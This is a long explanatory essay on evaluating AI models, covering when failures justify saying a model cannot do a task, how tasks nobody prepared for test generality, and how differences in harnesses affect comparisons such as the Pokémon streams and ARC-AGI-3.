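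Their analysis left out the second step of training, which turns the model into an assistant, because it was much shorter than the first. In 2024, the same researchers did a follow-up study of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering). They found large improvements, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but o1 still did better when the answer was probable text.

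Language models were solving historical ciphers by the autumn of 2026, so anyone who had concluded in 2023 that they can't do ciphers would have been wrong. According to AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an engineer named Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter from Napoleon's wars in six hours. The letter had gone unread for more than 200 years. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, told AFP in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

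The security expert Bruce Schneier passed on an account of another case in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026). According to the account, a user only asked the model to see whether it could break any of the unread messages on a website about Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Astra picked a promising message and guessed that it contained the place name Rosenow twice. It then wrote a simulator of the machine and a program to search for settings consistent with the guess, and found the key.

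GPT-4 did badly when it had to decode the text directly, while Astra could write and run software. These are different tasks, so the two results don't measure how much models have improved at the same thing, but they show that GPT-4's failure was little evidence about codebreaking in general.

Contamination can't easily explain how a model solved a message that nobody had read, but the solution still has to be checked. Checking is fairly straightforward with Enigma, because a wrong key produces gibberish, but a very short cipher may have several readings that look sensible. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and a reader soon posted a link to a purported refutation. The cipher is only two lines long, so a plausible reading is weaker evidence of a correct solution than it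 would be for a whole letter.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a set of failures that many people took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase while keeping the rules the same:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
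- In Checker Jumping, two rows of n coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, in (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move, and one illegal move meant failure. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to roughly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this drop started at seven or eight discs.

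Near the collapse, the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days with three objections. (He credited most of the writing to the model Claude Opus.)

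**Output limits.** Lawsen estimated that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write. Most of the models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, which is enough for the 4,095 moves that twelve discs require (about 41,000 tokens) but not for thirteen discs (about 82,000). Those models could not have written out a full answer to the largest puzzles, so their failures there don't show whether they can reason.

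But eight discs need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but not most of them, because the models usually made an illegal move before they stopped. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first illegal move typically came after about 40 moves with eight discs, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested up to eight discs, and no model's answer was cut off.

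River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. The objection to this scoring is correct. The revised paper drops these puzzles, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 discs, but maintains that the main finding stands because most models already failed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

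When Lawsen changed the form of the answer and asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models did very well. But he ran few trials. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so the models had probably seen it many times. Shojaee and colleagues make much the same point to defend their decision not to allow tools. The result shows that the models could produce the method, but not that they could have worked it out themselves.

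In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the model didn't have to write long answers, but it still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often moving back and forth without progress.

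The River Crossing results were different. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, without ever separating an actor from their agent. The hard cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three. However, the model also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which most of the models Apple tested had failed.

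### Does a sudden collapse show a lack of reasoning?

A sharp drop in success on larger puzzles is weak evidence that a model's reasoning has broken down, because a constant error rate can produce the same drop. Suppose a model gets each move wrong 1% of the time, independently. It will solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs 73% of the time, with seven discs 28%, with eight discs 8%, and with ten discs about once in 30,000 attempts. The success rate falls only because the solution gets longer, from 31 moves with five discs to 1,023 with ten.

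If a model has a small, constant chance of error on each move, we should expect its scores to drop from near-perfect to zero as discs are added, because each disc doubles the length of the game. But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything Apple found. It doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first error earlier with 12 discs than with 10, or why the amount of reasoning declined.

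*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), the largest replication that year, has the same problem. It tested six models on nine puzzles of increasing difficulty. It assumed that a model that really follows an algorithm would get worse gradually, and that an abrupt collapse would suggest shallow pattern matching. But its own formula for the Tower of Hanoi sets the chance of success to the accuracy per move raised to the power of the number of moves. This predicts an abrupt drop whether or not the model follows an algorithm.

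Their results are still useful. All six models eventually failed, but the stronger ones lasted longer. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles overall and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple originally tested, often failed early.

Some of the failures may be due to the test rather than the models. Utsho and colleagues deliberately kept the token limit the same for harder puzzles, and they counted any mistake in the answer's format as a failure. On Sudoku, only two of the six models solved even the easiest level. The models did well elsewhere, so the most likely cause of this poor result is the test, which required the grid as a string of 81 characters. All six models are also older than the ones that solved the ciphers in the autumn of 2026, so we can't tell from this study where the newer models would fail.

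### What better elicitation changed

Two groups have shown that models of the same generation, or weaker ones, can go far beyond the supposed limits. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model without special reasoning training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. The system made all 1,048,575 required moves without a mistake.

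Each call to the model included the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for just one move and the position after it. The software called the model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins the vote with probability

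1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^3)

With an error rate of one in a thousand, voting selects a wrong answer about once in a billion votes. The chance of playing a million moves without a mistake is then about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and in the experiment they mostly were.

This success shows that GPT-4.1 mini can carry out the individual steps, and that software can make up for its rare mistakes. It doesn't show that the model can solve 20 discs in one answer, or that it can find the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues gave it the strategy to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one.

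Voting works less well when the errors aren't independent. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini the optimal strategy for Checker Jumping and compared several ways of running the model. With 11 pieces a side, it solved the puzzle in 14% of runs with one call per move and 76% with voting. A third method solved it in 100% of runs. When the votes disagreed, the model also played several moves ahead, and the software compared the predictions. With 12 pieces a side, the three methods solved the puzzle in 0%, 16% and 56% of runs, respectively.

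A tester who had tried only the first method with 12 pieces would have seen 50 failures in 50 runs, and might well have wrongly reported that o4-mini can't do the task.

Pushkin and Abbé also found why voting wasn't enough. Most moves were easy for the model, but at a few positions it was wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the wrong move. Different models got stuck at mostly different positions, which suggests the difficulty comes from the particular model rather than the puzzle.

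(Their work also casts some doubt on Apple's finding that supplying the method makes no difference. The method that Shojaee and colleagues supplied for Checker Jumping was a trial-and-error search, which is laborious to carry out by hand, and not the direct strategy that Pushkin and Abbé used.)

The narrow finding that reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves still holds, but the River Crossing results for six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi results beyond 12 discs do not. The broad conclusion about barriers to reasoning was never well supported, because it depends on whether reasoning includes error-free execution. Shojaee and colleagues think it does, and compare their test to a maths exam that forbids software. That is defensible, but a student would not normally get zero for one slip in 255 lines of working.

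### When is "cannot" justified?

In the made-up example, one failure under weak elicitation left a 30% chance that the model was capable. If further failures were independent, three failures in total would leave a chance of about 7%, and four about 3%. With good elicitation, two failures would bring it down to 1%.

But repeated runs of the same test are rarely independent. If a token limit cuts off every answer, a thousand failures give no more evidence than one. The 50 failures of o4-mini also had a common cause. The strength of the evidence depends on how many different set-ups have failed, and these should differ in whatever is most likely to have gone wrong.

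As a practical rule, a tester can say "cannot" after failures in two or three set-ups of this kind, provided that:

1. The task has a solution, and the tester has checked.
2. The model succeeds at an easy version in the same format. If it can't do the easiest Sudoku, the tester should look at the format before concluding anything from the harder ones.
3. The tester has read a sample of the failures and found real errors, not refusals, truncated answers or misunderstandings of the question.
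4. Somebody who wanted the model to succeed has made a serious attempt, with time to reason, worked examples, smaller steps and any tools that the claim allows.

Testers can always do more to meet the fourth condition. A sensible minimum is the effort a motivated user would make, and claims with higher stakes need more. A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should try much harder than a journalist writing about how well a model plays chess. None of this is necessary for a claim about how the product performs for an ordinary customer.

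A claim that a model cannot do a task needs a model version and a date, even when it is well supported. McCoy and colleagues named the exact version of GPT-4 they used, gpt-4-0613, and warned that others might answer differently. The historian Benjamin Breen writes in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026) that he thinks historians working with the best models could now make many advances, and that this wasn't so "as recently as last year". It is still true that "GPT-4 (version 0613) decoded 13% of improbable messages in 2023", but "Language models can't do ciphers" was too broad when the only evidence for it was GPT-4, and it was false three years later.

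## Is a task nobody prepared for the best test of a general model?

A task nobody prepared for is the best test of whether a model can do more than its developer prepared it to do, since success on prepared tasks cannot establish that. But the task may have little to do with what people need from the model, and once it becomes well known, developers may soon start preparing models for it.

### How developers buy skill

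François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at chess is a sign of general abilities in a person, who needed them to learn the game, but not in Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's engineers used their own general abilities to build a program that could do little except play chess.

Chollet thinks developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task, either by building in their own knowledge or by adding training data. He imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and looks up the nearest match. With unlimited data it could master the game but would still be useless at anything else. A real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could handle only 16 of the game's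 more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

So Chollet would rather measure generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. He distinguishes four levels:

- No generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every possible game never meets anything new.
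- Local generalisation. After training on many photos of cats and dogs, a program can sort photos of cats and dogs that it hasn't seen.
- Broad generalisation. A system copes with situations its creators couldn't foresee, within a wide field. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would qualify.
- Extreme generalisation. A system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except humans and possibly other intelligent species.

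It also matters whether the situation is new to the developer or only to the system. A program may face a position it has never seen, even though its developer anticipated such positions and wrote rules for them. Chollet calls success in such cases system-centric generalisation. His stricter standard, developer-aware generalisation, requires the situation to be new to both the system and its developer. He therefore wants test tasks that developers don't know in advance. Adding more tasks to a public test doesn't help much, since developers can prepare for those too.

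(Chollet goes on to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, doubts that the everyday notion reduces to this. The point about buying skill survives either way.)

The developer-aware standard is hard to apply to today's general-purpose models, because developers sometimes prepare a model for tasks outside its intended use. OpenAI, for example, chose chess games for GPT-4's training data. Even when a developer hasn't deliberately prepared a model for a task, a training set the size of the internet may contain thousands of examples of it. Outsiders usually can't check, and the developer may not know either.

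### Veo 3 as a vision system

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest experiment on tasks nobody prepared a model for. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested the company's Veo 3, which turns a text instruction and a starting picture into an eight-second video. People use Veo 3 to make clips, but the researchers gave it computer vision problems "zero-shot", meaning with no examples and no extra training.

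To find the edges in a photo, for instance, Wiedemer and colleagues used the photo as the first frame and asked for a video in which all edges turn into black outlines and everything else fades away. The end of the video is an edge map, which researchers normally get from software built for the purpose. They say removing noise was the only one of their perception tasks that developers explicitly train video models to do.

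They tried 62 tasks twelve times each and judged the results themselves. They also measured seven tasks more carefully, mostly with ten attempts per picture, and compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. Altogether they analysed 18,384 videos. Some of the main results were:

| Task | Veo 3, best of ten attempts | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges (score from 0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialised model |
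| Colouring in separate objects (overlap with the right answer, 0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor; the specialised tool SAM 2 does better |
| Lining up the right number of animals | up to 93% | about 69% for pure guessing |
| Solving 5 × 5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

The words "best of ten" matter a lot here. The animal pictures contained one to nine animals, so a guess is right one time in nine. With k attempts, the chance that at least one guess is right is

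1 − (1 − 1/9)^k

which is 11% for one attempt and 69% for ten. The 93% is still well above chance, but much less impressive than it looks alone. With the mazes, guessing isn't the problem. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that solved a maze on only 14% of attempts would still reach 78% with ten. (Some mazes are easier than others, so the real rate per attempt was probably higher.)

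Ten attempts are reasonable if a user can pick out the good one. A user can see whether a path through a maze crosses a wall, so they could generate ten videos and keep one that works. But Wiedemer and colleagues picked the best of ten edge maps by comparing them with the answer key, which a user doesn't have. Extra attempts can also reveal a systematic error. On puzzles that required Veo 3 to reflect or rotate an object, taking the majority answer of ten lowered the score because the model tended to use the wrong axis.

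Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero to suggest that the model has the ability, and a rate near one to show that it is reliable. The first standard is generous, since Veo 3 meets it for colourising a black-and-white photo with one success in twelve attempts.

But they have good reason to call their scores a lower bound. When they tried ten wordings of the same request to complete symmetrical patterns, single-attempt success on random patterns ranged from 4% to 68%. Veo 3 also coloured in objects better when the prompt asked for a green background than for a white one (0.74 against 0.66), which they suggest may be due to green screens in ordinary video. If so, the training videos had partly prepared the model for a task that nobody at Google had in mind.

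There is also some doubt about which model solved the tasks. In Google's service, a language model rewrites each prompt, and Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably solved their Sudoku. They checked that a language model on its own, Gemini 2.5 Pro, couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry patterns or a robot navigation task from the picture, so the video model seems to have contributed to at least those solutions.

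### What later tests confirmed

Several groups have since found that video models solve short problems much better than long ones. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Veo 3 on twelve kinds of problems, with six attempts at each problem. Veo 3 could trace a route through a simple layout, though not on every attempt, and almost always failed on long routes with many branches. The paper concluded that Veo 3 was "not yet reliable" as a reasoner on its own.

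A video can also end correctly after breaking the rules on the way. *VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used 50 tasks in which the steps matter. Veo 3.1 scored 66% when judged by its last frames, but 30% when judged by its whole videos. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 70% and 24%. The maze scores in the Veo 3 experiment don't have this problem, because Wiedemer and colleagues used a program to check the path frame by frame.

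Low scores in this field should be interpreted as carefully as high ones. In *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the best video model scored 51 out of 100. He and colleagues wanted tasks near the limit of current models, so they accepted a task only if at least one leading model solved a sample of it and at least one failed. The middling score partly reflects this selection. Models also broke down more often on line drawings than on realistic pictures of the same problem, so some failures on abstract puzzles may come from the unfamiliar look of the picture rather than from poor reasoning.

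*Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) provides the best support for Chollet's argument. It compared image generators with specialised tools on eleven sets of pictures and allowed one attempt per picture, which removes the best-of-ten problem. One kind of task was to mark the object that a phrase describes. On a standard set of everyday photos, the best specialised tool scored 79.4 and the best generator 70.7, but the generator led by 82.5 to 75.5 on paintings and by 55.9 to 18.0 on manga.

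The test on photos compares a prepared tool with a general model that, as far as anyone outside knows, had no such preparation. Manga is unfamiliar to both, and the specialised tools lost most of their skill on it while the generators kept much more of theirs. A test on photos alone would have hidden this difference. The generators had probably seen plenty of manga during training, but Di and colleagues point out that they are unlikely to have seen much with the objects marked.

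Di and colleagues also found that Qwen-Edit-2511, a generator from Alibaba, was far better than the other generators at estimating how far away things are, and that it beat the specialised tools on street scenes. But its developers had published a technical report that mentions depth estimation among the training examples, so the result doesn't show a skill nobody prepared it for. Google and OpenAI don't disclose what they trained their generators on, so outsiders can't rule out the same explanation for those generators' results.

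### A list of odd tasks is still a list

Even if a model succeeds at many tasks nobody prepared it for, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) deny in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that this would measure general ability. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots, a room for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Any set of tasks is finite and specific, and researchers tend to choose tasks that are easy to obtain.

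Raji and colleagues wrote about ImageNet and GLUE, two popular tests of image recognition and language, but their objection also applies to the Veo 3 experiment. Veo 3 succeeded at least once on every one of the 62 tasks, and more than a dozen failures, including depth maps, word searches and folding laundry, are in a separate appendix. So although the 62 tasks look like a broad sample of vision, they can't be used to estimate what share of vision tasks Veo 3 can do. They do support Wiedemer and colleagues' main claim, that Veo 3 can do many things nobody trained it for. A claim about how general the model is would need a list of tasks drawn up before anyone saw the results.

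Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, take a different line. They find three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence. Generality is the assumption that a system should do well across a wide range of tasks, stability that some fixed set of tasks can represent this, and realism that a real property called intelligence explains the results. They reject stability and realism and keep generality, which they define as a model's average performance over the tasks in its environment:

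E(M) = the average of f(M, t), with each task t drawn from a distribution Q

Part of their evidence is that models with higher scores on ARC, Chollet's puzzle test, don't consistently do better on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. This is a fair argument against using odd puzzles to choose a product, but a weaker one against Chollet, who never meant ARC to predict what users like.

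Their definition also doesn't escape the museum, because somebody has to choose Q. A photo editor and a vision researcher would choose very different tasks and could rank the same two models in opposite orders. Dhar and colleagues try to get round this by arranging tasks by difficulty, h, and measuring how tightly a model's successes cluster:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, and generality = 1/S

Here ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the successes. Taken literally, the formula wrongly gives a lower generality to a model that can do more. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets about 3.5, while one that does the same up to difficulty 10 gets about 0.11.

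A more practical worry is that an odd task may measure nothing anyone needs. Raji and colleagues quote Kiri Wagstaff's observation that many machine-learning researchers had sought the best classifier for irises or mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. Usefulness also depends on things a score leaves out, such as speed. In tests by Di and colleagues, the specialised tool Depth Anything V2 processed 828 images a minute and Qwen-Edit-2511 processed 1.5, so someone with a million ordinary photos to measure would choose the specialised tool even if the scores were equal.

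### How a task becomes a target

When a model unexpectedly succeeds at a task, developers have a reason to train for it, and then it is no longer a task nobody prepared for. This happened quickly with video models. Wiedemer and colleagues published their maze results in September 2025. By February 2026, *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) offered a very large training set for visual reasoning. In May, *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) described training video models directly on mazes and similar puzzles.

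Other researchers adapted generators to ordinary vision work. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) introduced Vision Banana, an image generator adapted in this way, which scored 69.9 at labelling street scenes, against 65.2 for the specialised tool SAM 3. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a video generator that often matched or beat specialised models, in some cases with a small fraction of the training data. These results support the prediction that generators would become general vision systems. But vision is now an intended use of the adapted models, so their scores no longer measure what a generator can do without preparation.

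In the most famous case, a much sillier one, the programmer Simon Willison asks each new language model to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code, so a model that produces text has to work out where the wheels, wings and pedals go. Willison explained in *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles* that he started because he found the usual leaderboards unsatisfying. The pictures became a regular part of model launches, and a pelican on a bicycle appeared briefly in a Google keynote in 2025.

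People began to suspect that the laboratories were training for the pelican test. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, replied that they would get caught, because he would try other animals on other vehicles. He also quoted a denial by Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, "we do not hill climb on svg art", which is weaker evidence than a test would be.

Castillo (2026) ran that test in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*. He combined eight animals with six vehicles and had each of seven models draw all 48 combinations three times, producing 1,008 pictures. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated them. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. After allowing for the difficulty of each combination, Castillo found no laboratory whose models drew the pelican on a bicycle significantly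 better than expected. Most pelicans and most bicycles in the other pictures faced right, so the fact that all 21 pelicans on bicycles did too is little reason for suspicion.

This is decent evidence against blatant cheating by one laboratory, but weaker evidence against modest cheating, because the margins of error were about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. The adjustment for difficulty also compares each laboratory with the average of the seven, so if all of them had trained equally for the pelican, the improvement would look as if pelicans were easier to draw. Only the raw rankings count against that possibility. The most useful comparison is with the heron, a similar bird with no famous test, which the models drew better than the pelican.

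Castillo couldn't detect general training on SVG drawings, which he says Google does openly. Such training isn't cheating, and it probably makes the models more useful. But in Chollet's terms, it makes the pelican a new example of a familiar task rather than an unfamiliar task, and switching to an otter on a scooter doesn't change that. Willison (2026) praised the experiment and called his own benchmark "deeply unscientific". He had already introduced a new pelican test in November 2025, much as ARC has had successive versions up to ARC-AGI-3.

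## How much help may each model be given before the comparison stops being fair?

There is no fixed limit. A tester can give two models a great deal of help and still compare them fairly, as long as the conclusion is about the models with that help. A comparison of the models themselves stops being fair when the difference in help could account for the difference in scores. This happens easily with games, because a language model can't play a video game until somebody writes a harness to connect it to the game.

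### From the screen to the move

In the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, the player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal from the effects of its actions. For each move, a harness goes through roughly these steps:

1. It reads the state of the game, a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours, and turns it into text, a picture or both.
2. It adds whatever else the model will see, such as the legal actions, earlier moves, notes or a map.
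3. It sends all this to the model, which reasons and then replies with an action or a request for a tool (a route-finder, for example).
4. It runs the tool or carries out the action.
5. It settles what to keep for the next turn. When the record outgrows what the model can read at once, the harness has to drop or summarise something.

Karten, in *Continual Harness*, writes the model's choice of action at step t as

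aₜ ∼ π(· | oₜ, zₜ)

Here oₜ is the model's current observation, zₜ is what the harness has saved so far, and π gives the probability of each action. The model determines π, but the harness largely determines oₜ and zₜ, so a score measures the model and harness together.

This wouldn't matter much for rankings if a good harness helped every model equally. Suppose it doesn't, and two models get these (invented) scores:

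| | Plain harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 30 | 80 |

Model A leads by 10 points in the plain harness, 40 to 30, and model B leads by 20 in the rich one, 80 to 60. The rich harness adds 20 points to A's score and 50 to B's, a difference of 30 that statisticians call an interaction. Averaging the two harnesses gives A 50 and B 55, but B's lead in the average only reflects the tester's choice of these two harnesses.

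Suppose one team publishes A's score in the rich harness and another publishes B's score in the plain one. A seems to be ahead by 30 points. Nobody could tell from the two scores that B scores higher when both models get the rich harness.

### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

In early 2025 Anthropic promoted its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly on its progress in the Game Boy game Pokémon Red. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran a public stream of Claude playing. Joel Z, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, then started a stream of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, which is almost the same game. By April, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude while taking about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. Google employees promoted this as a win.

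The two models received quite different help. Both were bad at reading the game's screen, so text descriptions of it were valuable. Claude got screenshots with a grid of coordinates drawn over them, while Gemini got more detailed text labels and a text map. Claude also had a tool that walked to any spot Claude named, but only within the visible screen. From 14 April, Gemini could consult a second copy of itself, which had instructions for a standard route-finding procedure and could plan a path halfway across an explored map. This got Gemini through a maze where it had been stuck.

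Joel Z also changed the harness during the run. For example, when he noticed Gemini making up routes between floors, he edited the prompt to discourage it from planning them. That's a sensible way to develop a harness, but it meant Gemini's progress partly reflected what he had learned about its mistakes. He was open about this and asked people not to treat the stream as a benchmark.

Luck also affected the results. Gemini failed one section because its bag was full and it couldn't accept an item it needed, and Claude took very different amounts of time to get out of the same cave on different attempts. A single attempt took weeks, so averaging over many was impractical. The streams showed that Gemini in Joel Z's harness got further than Claude in Hershey's, but they were weak evidence about which model was better at Pokémon.

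Taking away the help wouldn't have shown which model was better, because a test can't rank models that all do very badly. Without a refined harness, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had trouble leaving the bedroom where the game begins. In lmgame-Bench, a benchmark made of video games, 40% of runs without a harness did no better than random play.

Newer models need much less help. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with a harness that supplied only vision. Anthropic reported the same of Claude Fable 5, with a "minimal, vision-only harness" in the words that Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* quotes. Without a text map or a route-finder, much more of the credit goes to the model. (Some may still go to the many Pokémon walkthroughs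 on the internet.)

Another way to reduce the programmer's share is to have the model build its own help. The harness that Karten describes starts with no memories or ready-made tools, and the model writes notes, reusable programs and changes to its own prompt as it plays. In Pokémon Red and Emerald, the model reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently this way as with a hand-crafted harness. Somebody still had to write the underlying software, but it contains no advice about Pokémon.

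### ARC-AGI-3 starts with almost no help

In November 2025 ARC Prize, the nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded to run the ARC tests, warned that outsiders often use different prompts and choose different data, which rules out a like-for-like comparison of their scores. When it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it gave every model on the official leaderboard the same prompt and the same minimal harness. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the aim was to measure the model's general intelligence and exclude the human intelligence that goes into a system built for the task. Chollet argued that if ordinary people can work out a new game without special guidance, a generally intelligent machine should be able to as well.

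People had solved all 135 games, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and Grok 4.20 scored zero. These numbers are easy to misread, because they aren't the share of games solved. For each level that a model completes, it gets

(human actions / model's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. The human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes ten times as many actions as that person gets 1% for the level, even though it has finished it. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games.

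Test results supported excluding task-specific harnesses, since high scores with them mostly reflected the work of the people who wrote the harnesses. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Without the harness, it scored 0% on both. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* reports that ARC Prize also built a harness containing as much human intelligence as possible to demonstrate the problem, and it scored 95.3% on the public games.

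But The Decoder took the Duke result to show that custom-built strategies don't transfer to games their makers haven't seen. Two games are weak evidence for such a general claim, and the unfamiliar one may have been harder. Later evidence also counts against the claim. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 competition for offline systems with a score of 72.56%. Competition scores come from games the teams can't see, so at least one system built for the contest did transfer to unfamiliar games.

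The community leaderboard, which admits only general-purpose systems, has scores from 5.2% to 100% on the 25 public games. These scores are weaker evidence of transfer because the makers report their own scores, use different models, and could study the games while building their systems.

Karten describes a more controlled comparison, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro played the public games in two general-purpose harnesses. It scored 20.54% in the self-improving harness from the Pokémon experiments and 8.25% in an adaptation of an existing agent called Hermes. Gemini completed more levels with Hermes (70, against 64), but on those levels it took on average 15.3 times as many actions as the human baseline, compared with 1.48 times in the other harness. A test that counted only completed levels would have ranked Hermes first. Gemini played each game only once in each harness, and the limits on the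 number of actions differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### The dispute about memory

By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had the best official score, but it was only 7.8%. OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games, so it reviewed the model's attempts. It found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, keeping only its past moves and some brief notes. Without the plans behind those moves, Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

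OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off as the official harness does. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

Because the formula is squared, a model only needs to cut its actions to about 58% (1/√3) of the earlier number to triple its score on levels it can already finish. A player who remembers what the buttons do wastes fewer moves, so it isn't surprising that memory has a large effect on this score.

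Memory does not seem to be the sort of help that ARC Prize was right to exclude. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* aims to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. A harness that discards reasoning meets this standard in that every model gets the same software, but the human testers could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. OpenAI's settings also contain no information about the games, so they seem much closer to restoring the model's ordinary memory than to telling it how to play.

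Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his reply. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to all users of a company's API. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

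The official conditions may also have differed between models. ARC Prize used the same harness for Claude and GPT, but the interface it used for OpenAI's models may have lacked features that Anthropic's interface already offered.

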